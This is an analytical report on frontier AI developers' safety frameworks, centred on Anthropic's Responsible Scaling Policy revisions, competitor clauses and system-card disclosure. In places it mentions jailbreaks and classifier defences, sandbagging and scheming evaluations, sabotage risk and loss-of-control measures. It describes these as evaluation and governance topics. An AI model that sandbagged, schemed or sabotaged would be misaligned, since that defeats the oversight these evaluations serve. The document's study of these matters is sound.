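METR checks whether each of the twelve frameworks contains certain elements. All include safeguards for released models and some form of accountability, and eleven include security for model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. By METR's count, the frameworks from Naver, Cohere and Nvidia lack capability thresholds. Whether these three companies kept the Seoul promise depends on whether another kind of threshold can count instead. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that even similar frameworks differ in how often companies run evaluations and how much margin they leave below a threshold.

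Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI set a much harder test, with 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A framework scores 0 percent on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject, 50 percent for moderate detail and 100 percent for an exemplary commitment, with tentative wording such as "we may consider" scoring lower than "we will".

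Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, for a version of its policy that it has since replaced. OpenAI scored 33 percent, G42 24, Meta 21, Google DeepMind 20, and Microsoft and Amazon 18 each. Nvidia and xAI each scored 16, Magic 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8. The median was 18 percent.

Three weaknesses run through nearly all the frameworks:

- **Unknown risks.** No company scored above 10 percent for committing to look for dangers outside its existing categories.
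- **Acceptable risk.** Every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. None stated a probability along with a severity.
- **Loss of control.** The median score for measures against models that escape human control was 6 percent. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

The frameworks also contain almost no measurable targets for safeguards. No company promised, for instance, that fewer than 1 percent of attempts to get around its filters would succeed. None promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, either.

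Like the scores for the White House commitments, these scores measure documents rather than conduct, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. A company could set its thresholds far too high and still score well for having them. The ranking also depends on the method. AI Lab Watch, which looked at more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead. SaferAI helped G42 write the framework that came third, as the paper discloses.

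Comparing the frameworks with one another is more useful than comparing them with aviation and nuclear power standards, against which a young industry can be expected to score low. A framework that combined the best provision from any of the twelve on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. That figure may be slightly too high, because taking the highest of twelve scores also picks up any lenient marking. But it suggests that companies could improve their frameworks considerably by copying one another. The largest gap is in governance, where the combined score would be 75 percent and the median is 20, and where improvements such as appointing a risk officer or hiring an auditor don't require a scientific breakthrough.

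But 16 of the 65 best scores came from companies outside the five leading developers. Some of those companies may have promised more because they were less likely to have to act on their promises.

### Revisions and legal versions

Two companies weakened parts of their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were studying them. xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to external testing of its safeguards and used "would" for many of its promises. The final version, published in August, dropped the testing commitment and mostly used "may". The draft also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capability, and the final version left them out. METR still counts xAI among the nine companies with capability thresholds, so a company can stay in that count after weakening its framework.

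Google DeepMind's changes were subtler. Its earlier framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of a dangerous acceleration of AI research. Version 3.0, from September 2025, refers only to substantial acceleration over historical rates. The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues accept that such edits may reflect learning or simpler drafting, but neither company gave a clear justification. Both sets of changes came before California's law took effect, so enforcement of that law can't fully explain the softer wording.

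The law has also encouraged companies to write separate compliance documents. In May 2026 OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* that explains how it meets legal requirements, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI calls the new document its official framework under California's law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. If California can enforce only the official document, promises that appear solely in the other one remain voluntary. Stelling and colleagues note that the meaning of a violation is still legally unclear, so a court might take a broader view. For now, whether the state could enforce a promise may depend on which document contains it.

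### When a competitor releases a dangerous model

Several frameworks allow a company to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists four conditions for doing this. The company must rigorously confirm that the risk has changed, conclude that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall danger, publicly announce the adjustment, and remain more protective than the competitor.

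Google DeepMind added a looser provision in version 3.0 of its framework. According to Stelling and colleagues, the provision allows the company to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little risk relative to competitors' models, but doesn't specify how to decide. Anthropic's May 2025 policy also had a competitor clause.

The argument for these clauses is that if anyone can download a model that helps with cyberattacks, a filter on an equally capable model may stop very few attackers but will still inconvenience legitimate users. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would also prevent some defensive security work. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, has warned that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker protections. That company might then lose customers and some of its influence over the industry's behavior.

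A second unprotected model can still add to the harm, which weakens the argument. It may be cheaper, more reliable or easier to use than the first, and so attract people who would not otherwise have tried an attack. In Anterola and colleagues' terms, it can raise the number of attempts even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. The first model may also become unavailable, for instance if its developer withdraws it from an online service.

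The clauses could also lower standards across the industry, because once one company relaxes its safeguards, others can cite it to justify doing the same. A developer that never signed the Seoul commitments, such as DeepSeek, could start the process. Companies would also have to judge a rival's safeguards from outside, often without a public record of what those safeguards are, and they would have a commercial interest in finding them inadequate.

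OpenAI's conditions address much of this. The public announcement would give outsiders a chance to challenge its reasoning, and the promise to remain more protective than the rival would stop it from matching the worst developer. But OpenAI could still lower its protections gradually, staying just above a rival whose own protections kept falling. A fixed minimum that applied whatever competitors did would prevent that, but OpenAI would have to accept the commercial cost.

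Meta's approach is riskier because the comparison with rivals' models is part of the threshold. A model reaches Meta's critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's model already enables the same attack, Meta's model may never reach that level, and Meta would not have to relax a safeguard or announce anything.

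## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. For most of that period, it appeared to promise to stop building stronger models if it couldn't make them safe. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, arguing that if a careful company stopped alone, less careful ones would take the lead. Anthropic has documented these changes and some of its own lapses in unusual detail, so the RSP is a good case for studying what happens to a voluntary promise as it becomes harder to keep.

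### A promise to pause, with an exception

The original policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which set out the safeguards required at each level of model ability. If Anthropic couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place in time, it would pause development and deployment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund, says Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

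The promise had an exception from the start. Version 1.0 let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. Version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024, made the exception much easier to meet. Anthropic might reduce its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the danger.

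From October 2024, a footnote made an exception to Anthropic's promise to pause if a less careful rival was near the frontier. Such rivals are common in a competitive industry, so the promise depended largely on other companies. Many people still took it to be binding, and Williams and Freund write that Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

### Four lapses and a narrower security standard

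When it released version 2.0, Anthropic also reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed four lapses:

- It finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of autonomy without amending the policy, which the text arguably required.
- Some evaluations left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as asking it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
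- The evaluations in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold safety margin for further scaling that the policy mentioned.

Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. The missing techniques were the most worrying in principle. The three-day delay hardly matters, and outsiders could recognise it as a lapse only because Anthropic had promised a specific interval. The company then extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushed testing gave worse results. It also amended the policy to acknowledge that its methods couldn't yet predict the safety margin with confidence. Both changes are defensible, but they made the policy easier to comply with.

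Version 2.1, from March 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It also split the AI research threshold in two. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, and the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

Version 2.2, released on 14 May 2025, narrowed the range of attackers that the ASL-3 security standard had to cover. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. It now excluded sophisticated insiders in general, as well as any insider compromised by a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Later that month it activated its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping novices produce chemical or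 biological weapons.

The timing suggests that Anthropic adjusted the standard to what it could meet. Holden Karnofsky, who advised the company on the RSP and later led its rewriting, has said that staff disagreed about what the standard covered, with some thinking it meant preventing theft even by skilled employees with authorised access to the weights. He considers that unrealistic in the time available. The revision made the promise more accurate, but the standard no longer covered some of the people best placed to steal a model. Anthropic may still have had some protection against them, since the security plans it published in October 2024 included an insider threat programme, a rule that more than one person must authorise access to the weights, and fake weights to lure intruders.

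### What the old policy achieved

Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea for such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He knows the policy's effects better than almost anyone, but he has an interest in defending the version he wrote. He says he wanted companies to work on safeguards more urgently, try out practices that regulators could later require, and build agreement about the risks. He says a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals.

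Karnofsky thinks the policy's clearest achievement is resistance to jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards) by people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic protects its models with classifiers, separate AI models that screen users' requests and the answers. Karnofsky says researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the RSP had created pressure to resist jailbreaks.

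The classifiers also needed cooperation from many teams that had other work. Engineers had to build them into the company's products and run them cheaply. Someone had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked and decide who deserved an exemption. Companies that offer Anthropic's models on their own platforms had to run the same classifiers. Management had publicly committed to the goal, so staff who put it at risk met resistance. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without something very similar to the RSP, although he isn't sure the result was worth the effort.

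This is an insider's judgement, but it is better evidence than most frameworks can offer because it identifies decisions the policy changed and explains how. The protection was still incomplete. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers that August and raised its assessment of the weapons risk.

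Karnofsky thinks the RSP had a mixed effect on security. It led Anthropic to hire more security staff and concentrate on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how fast data can leave its systems, so that stealing something as large as a model would take a long time. He thinks this was a reasonable bet but worries that Anthropic neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

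Karnofsky thinks the policy did harm at its higher levels. People generally understood these to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve such security in that time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the company's models so heavily that it would have a similar effect. Concluding that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models fell short of the thresholds or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgements as a result, but outsiders have little way to check.

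Karnofsky also came to doubt that a pause would persuade anyone else to act. Anthropic had activated ASL-3 because it couldn't show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He argues that a company that pauses during such a long period of uncertainty will look alarmist, and that its competitors will treat the pause as an opportunity.

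### Version 3.0

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the lower research threshold, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out and required more subjective judgement than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to identify the most pressing risks from misaligned goals and explain how it had dealt with them. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway. On 24 February it released version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped both the threshold and the obligation. Karnofsky had been pushing for a rewrite for a year, so Opus 4.6 can't have been the original reason for it.

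The larger change was that Anthropic removed its implied promise to pause. Anthropic justified this by describing a collective action problem, where each party acting sensibly alone produces a worse result than all of them could achieve together. It argued that the total risk from AI depends on every leading developer. If one company paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy.

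Version 3.0 therefore separated what Anthropic would do regardless of what its competitors did from what it thought the whole industry should do. The table summarises this division as it stands in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help for people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
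| Ability to replace scarce experts in developing new weapons of these kinds | Apply similar protections to more uses, and advise governments on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security that could resist a state |
| AI with enough access and autonomy to commit serious sabotage | Report on abilities, behaviour, monitoring and risk | Make a strong argument that the models won't commit sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
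| Automated or dramatically faster research | Complete ambitious security projects, monitor all critical AI development, and test models' alignment | Make strong arguments covering state-backed users, malicious insiders and models with dangerous goals |

Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard in the first and third rows, but doesn't guarantee it. The change weakened the old policy's security requirements the most. Protection against theft by states had been part of the ASL-4 standard and is now only a recommendation. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections it already had.

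Some of the remaining promises are conditional. Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed if it has developed, or is about to develop, a highly capable model (one past the research threshold) and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The delay would last until Anthropic has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic also promises a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if it has strong evidence of them and the cost is comparable. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether such conditions apply. It would also struggle to show that nobody else will soon have an equally capable model, because OpenAI and Google are close behind or alongside it.

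Anthropic replaced the pause promise with two kinds of document. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic describes these as public goals, not hard commitments. Risk Reports weigh the overall risk against the benefits and are due every three to six months. They cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, which system cards may leave out. If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk but proceeds partly because competitors' models pose it too, the report needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission.

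### When a lone pause reduces risk

A simple example shows what the collective action argument depends on. All the figures are invented. Suppose a careful developer has a 60 percent chance of leading the industry if it carries on. The risk of catastrophe is 4 percent if it leads and 10 percent if a careless rival does. The overall risk is then

0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 10% = 6.4%.

If the careful developer pauses to improve its safeguards, the risk from its own model falls to 1 percent, but its chance of leading falls to 20 percent. If no rival pauses, the overall risk rises to

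0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.2%.

If rivals match the pause, which has probability *q*, everyone improves their safeguards and the risk is 1 percent. The expected risk from pausing is *q* × 1% + (1 − *q*) × 8.2%, which is lower than 6.4 percent only if *q* is greater than 25 percent.

The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and keeps the others.

| Assumption | Risk if the developer carries on | Risk if it pauses alone | Chance of matching needed |
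|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 6.4% | 8.2% | More than 25% |
| A careless rival's lead carries a 20% risk | 10.4% | 16.2% | More than 38% |
| A careless rival's lead carries a 6% risk | 4.8% | 5.0% | More than 5% |
| Better safeguards reduce the risk only to 3%, even if everyone adopts them | 6.4% | 8.6% | More than 39% |
| The developer keeps a 40% chance of leading after it pauses | 6.4% | 6.4% | Any chance at all |
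| The careful developer's own lead carries an 8% risk without a pause | 8.8% | 8.2% | None |

Anthropic's argument is strongest if its rivals are much more dangerous than it is and a pause would lose it much of its lead. If the careful developer is only slightly safer than the others, as in the last row, pausing reduces the risk even if no one else pauses. A short delay that barely affects its position may also reduce the risk. The company making the decision has to estimate these figures itself, and it has a large commercial interest in concluding that it is careful, that its rivals are reckless, and that they wouldn't pause too.

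A conditional promise avoids some of the danger. Suppose the developer agrees to pause only if its rivals do, and there is a 10 percent chance that they will. The expected risk is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 6.4%, or 5.86 percent, which is lower than the risk from carrying on regardless and lower than the 7.48 percent from pausing alone at the same odds. But if every company waits for the others, none of them pauses. Pausing first might make rivals more willing to join, and in this example it would be the better choice if it raised the chance that they pause too from 10 percent to more than 32.5 percent.

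Informed people disagree about that effect. Williams and Freund think a pause would have credibly signalled danger and could have spurred action on the collective action problem. Karnofsky thinks it would probably be counterproductive in the present political climate, though he can imagine circumstances in which a lone pause would be right. Neither side has much evidence, since no leading developer has yet paused alone for long enough to see whether others would follow.

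### Objections and reasons for approval

Williams and Freund reacted badly to version 3.0 at first but later became more positive. They worried mainly that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, whereas Anthropic could admit a high risk in a Risk Report and justify going ahead without provoking the same reaction. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

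They thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own. For example, it could have set a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals or required the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability, without giving up very much. They also argued that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation. The company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so readers of the new documents still have to rely mostly on its own account.

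Even so, they concluded that an honest statement of what Anthropic would do was better than a promise it was unlikely to keep. They had never expected it to pause. They pointed out that if Anthropic had left the commitment in place and used the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to claim that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. They also valued the reports on internal models and the reasons for proceeding, which no other frontier developer was publishing in a structured way.

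Others saw a broken promise and argued that Anthropic had benefited for years from a commitment it presented as firmer than it was. Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had almost no meaningful commitments left about decisions to release models. He objected that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself whether the argument is good.

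More accurately, Anthropic withdrew the promise before it came due. The company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and there is no public evidence that it trained or released a model in breach of the pause provision. But a promise gives outsiders little protection if the company can withdraw it once it sees what it would lose by keeping it, and readers who relied on this one had reason to feel misled. Keeping the promise would also have become increasingly difficult. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, and its new shareholders would have had a lot to lose from a long pause.

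### The Roadmap's first eight months

Anthropic revised version 3.0 four times in less than five months. Version 3.1, in April 2026, clarified the research threshold and stated that Anthropic could still pause even when the RSP didn't require it. Later that month, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Versions 3.3 and 3.4 followed in May and July. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists changes since February to the threshold for new kinds of weapons, the dates each report must cover, and the rules on redactions.

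Changes to the Roadmap are easier to see, because Anthropic keeps a dated log and the original wording of past goals. By late October, Anthropic had moved five of the goals it set in February to its archive, four as completed and one as retired.

The best result concerned jailbreaks. Anthropic had aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal method of finding them that did at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. It finished in October 2026. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* compares the automated system with human submissions on eight bounty questions and three generations of classifiers, which made 24 pairs. The system beat the best human submission in 23 and equalled it in the other. It took one or two days, whereas the bounties had taken weeks or months. Anthropic ran and judged the comparison itself, but it had published the goal and a rough test of success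 eight months earlier.

The results of other goals were less clear. Anthropic chose two ambitious security projects by early April, as planned. One was a prototype of a research environment with extreme security, including isolated networks. In May Anthropic moved the deadline for the project's first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on more basic security improvements, and said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. In October it reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" but had not focused on the physical security controls that the goal also mentioned. The other project, a way of checking that outputs come from a particular set of model weights, produced a working prototype.

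Anthropic completed a report on how long to retain customers' data, then decided not to set another public goal on the subject. It also counted a policy framework as meeting its goal of a roadmap for policymakers, and announced this in July, a week after the target date.

Under the retired alignment goal, Anthropic had promised to check a sample of its training data against the constitution that describes how its Claude models should behave, and to test its alignment arguments thoroughly. It began the data checks but stopped running them routinely because they turned up nothing that existing reviews had missed. It tested its arguments less extensively than it had intended. Anthropic disclosed both facts and said it was reconsidering which alignment goals would be most useful. For now, the Roadmap has dated goals for security, safeguards and policy but none specifically for alignment.

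This record supports part of Karnofsky's case. Anthropic moved staff to security work it considered more valuable, which a rigid commitment might have prevented, and anyone can compare the old wording with the outcome. But the company faces only some embarrassment if it misses or abandons a goal. Anthropic says its remaining goals include making a proposal on embedded evaluators by 15 December 2026 and broadly strengthening security by July 2027.

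### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

The hardest test of the new policy has been its threshold for research automation. If AI speeds up the development of better AI, all the other dangers could arrive sooner than safeguards do. Version 3.0 replaced the two earlier thresholds with one, set at roughly the level of the higher one. In version 3.4, Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automation.

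Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one. These gains multiply, so if computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold in a normal year and 81-fold in a year at double speed. Doubling researchers' output might not double the speed, since twice the work doesn't always produce twice the progress.

The speed is difficult to measure, and Anthropic has struggled with this in its Risk Reports. In the first report, in February 2026, it argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that by August Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went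 into Anthropic's products and systems. Anthropic still estimated the acceleration at less than twofold.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR had seen the private version of the report and calculated that its figures implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. That is so close to two that small choices about the baseline could decide whether the models had crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking they had not.

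Anthropic changed its position in November, in documents for its stock market listing. In the first filing, on 26 October, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred, and that it might be about to meet the threshold. On 10 November it said it had determined that the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold.

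The two statements are compatible, because the policy allows Anthropic to act on an expected doubling as well as an observed one. Acting early makes sense, since benchmark results lag behind the research that produced them. But outsiders can't examine the forecasts. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination on Anthropic's website, and Anthropic doesn't say in the filing which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects. METR has said that Anthropic's redactions kept it from communicating some of the forecasts.

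Under the policy in force until February, a similar finding would probably have required Anthropic either to pause until it had security that Karnofsky thought unattainable or to invoke the escape clause publicly. Version 3.4 requires neither. Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications and would report further. It announced a delay to its next training run at the end of November, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented the company's steps as voluntary.

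The finding may not trigger an outside review. At minimum, the policy requires one when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 has not. But the plan for companies past the threshold includes outside review, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one at any time. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August report, although METR reviewed the section on research at Anthropic's invitation.

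The same plan calls for comprehensive records of all critical AI development, and for AI systems to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or other models. Anthropic had expected to reach the threshold no sooner than early 2027 and to have finished most of its safety goals by then. In November 2026 it declared the threshold met. The target date for the monitoring is 1 January 2027.

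## Safety reports published with new models

Anthropic said in a public system card that it thought Claude Mythos 5.2 was below its research threshold. Most leading developers publish such a card with each major model, and the card is usually where outsiders can first see whether a company has followed its safety framework. Even under California's law, companies decide most of what their cards contain and how much a reader can check.

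### What a reader can check

In a full card, a company reports how its model did on tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon. The card also covers how often the model refuses harmful requests, whether it deceives users, which safeguards the company added, and why the company considered the model fit for release.

In its safety report for GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, OpenAI named the outside testers and what each had tested, according to its survey response for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices. Apollo Research looked for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. SecureBio and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested biological abilities. The Center also tested hacking, as did the security company Irregular and Britain's AI Security Institute. Readers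 can ask these organizations whether the description is accurate, although confidentiality agreements limit what they may disclose about the period before release. OpenAI said it had given outside testers both early versions and final launch candidates, so the tests covered something very close to the model that customers received.

Google's account of Gemini 3.1 Pro, also from 2026, is harder to check on this point. Google told the institute that it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" after the final round of safety tests and had not mentioned them in the model card. The changes may well have been trivial, but readers can't check that without a description of them or the results of a few repeated tests. Google pointed to its fuller report on Gemini 3.0 Pro, which it considered its last "new" flagship under its safety framework.

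Readers can learn very little from a claim based on a real experiment if the company leaves out the numbers. Suppose a company reports "no significant uplift" in its model card after a trial of whether a model helps novices plan a dangerous laboratory procedure. In the trial, 9 of the 20 people with the model succeeded, as did 6 of the 20 without it. The difference is 15 percentage points, but with so few people the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −15 to +45 points. The effect is not statistically significant, but the result is compatible with a very large one. Readers can work this out only if the company publishes the sample size and the two success rates. The Future of Life Institute found that no company had run a trial of this kind on the flagship model the institute assessed.

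*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies tended to report risk evaluations but gave too little information for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has already seen the questions in a test of refusals, for example, may look safer than it is.

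### Three disputed releases in 2025

In 2025 Google, OpenAI and xAI each released a major model without a safety report.

| Model | Release | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | Short card on 16 April, longer report in late June |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None |
| Grok 4 | 9 July | Card dated 20 August |

Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro an "experimental" release and planned to publish a model card later, according to TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025). On 2 April, Google told Fortune (2025) that it had tested the model before release and that more safety information was "forthcoming". Transformer replied that without a card, outsiders had no idea whether Google had done any safety evaluations. It also argued that Google's earlier promises clearly covered the model, since the company had advertised it as state of the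 art on many benchmarks.

Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was six pages long and appeared 22 days after the model's release. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported that Google was by then calling the model a "preview" but also making it widely available to American college students. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, noticed that the card lacked important results, such as those from attempts to obtain instructions for biological weapons. He thought Google had either not finished its testing or adopted a policy of withholding results until a full release. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a detailed technical report once per model family, after general availability, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities.

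*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) describes an open letter from August in which 60 British parliamentarians made that accusation. Google answered that it was keeping its Seoul commitments and that Britain's AI Security Institute had been among the testers. The Seoul and White House texts don't set a deadline for reports, so Google could defend its timing on a literal reading. But the purpose of reporting is to let others judge a model's risks while they can still act on them, and for the first three weeks they had almost no information. The parliamentarians asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers and the dates of their tests. Meeting these requests would have removed most of the ambiguity.

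OpenAI said it would not publish a report for GPT-4.1 because the model was "not a frontier model". Its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, released two days later with a report, did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. OpenAI's argument is more serious than Google's, since a weaker model should usually be less dangerous than a stronger one that has passed its tests. But it can also have weaker safeguards. OpenAI was also promoting GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, for which it had published safety results. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could know whether GPT-4.1 crossed the thresholds GPT-4o had stayed below. In May OpenAI opened a web page with continuing results from some of its safety tests, including GPT-4.1's. The page covered harmful content, jailbreaks and factual errors, but not biological or cyber abilities.

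xAI released Grok 4 with no safety documentation, and researchers at rival companies criticised it publicly. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI didn't publish any results at the time. Its card came six weeks after the release. xAI published its next cards, for Grok 4 Fast in September and Grok 4.1 in November, on the day of release.

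Google also improved its practice, releasing a full report under its safety framework with Gemini 3.0 Pro. Criticism may have contributed to these changes, but California was also about to make reports compulsory. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Making a model available to others counts as deployment unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A preview offered to students across the country would be hard to fit into that exception.

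The act also defines "frontier" by a fixed threshold for training compute instead of letting each company decide what counts. But outsiders often can't tell which models exceed the threshold, because training compute is among the things companies disclose least about, according to Wan and colleagues. A developer could release a model without a report, and the public might not know whether the law required one.

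### Reporting on 2026 models

Nobody appears to publish a systematic record of how many days pass between a model's release and its safety report. The Future of Life Institute has no indicator for this. Wan and colleagues score whether companies disclosed capability and risk results at the time of release, but their latest scores are for 2025 models. For 2026, there is better evidence on how fully companies reported than on how quickly.

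According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented evaluation processes linked to their safety frameworks. Its reviewers thought OpenAI covered the broadest range of risks, and they praised Anthropic's tests of automated research and of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. Google gave less detail in its model cards. Meta had increased its testing but left out manipulation. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's assessment, including no data on whether its model could automate AI research. The reviewers had little or nothing to assess for Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

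On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across almost every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks for some of them for less than $50 a run. Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, to the public in June. Software companies and governments therefore had about two months' notice of what such a model could do before the public could use one.

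Chinese developers publish much less. Z.ai answered the survey, unlike Alibaba and DeepSeek, and told the institute that it had commissioned no independent tests of dangerous capabilities before release. Reviewers credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

Part of the difference may come from Chinese regulation. China requires algorithm registration with the authorities and security assessments before public release, so a company may have told a regulator things it hasn't told the public. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of these rules so they wouldn't judge Chinese companies by American habits. It also found that no binding national rule or standard in China explicitly addresses severe risks from frontier models. Private filings are therefore unlikely to contain everything an American card does.

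### What the two indices measure

Wan and colleagues' Foundation Model Transparency Index measures whether companies disclose information. Of its 100 yes-or-no indicators, 34 concern the resources used to build a model (such as data, labour and energy), 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. Only ten of the 100 deal directly with the model's risks and the measures taken against them. The December 2025 edition covers 13 companies.

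The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, publishes grades of companies' safety practices. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts reviewed evidence on nine companies and gave each company a letter grade in each of six areas. The evidence covered 37 indicators, and each expert decided how much weight to give them.

The table gives each company's place in the first index and its grades in the second, where the top score is 4.3.

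| Company | Transparency Index | Safety Index, winter 2025 | Safety Index, summer 2026 | Grade for information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4th of 13 | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B+ |
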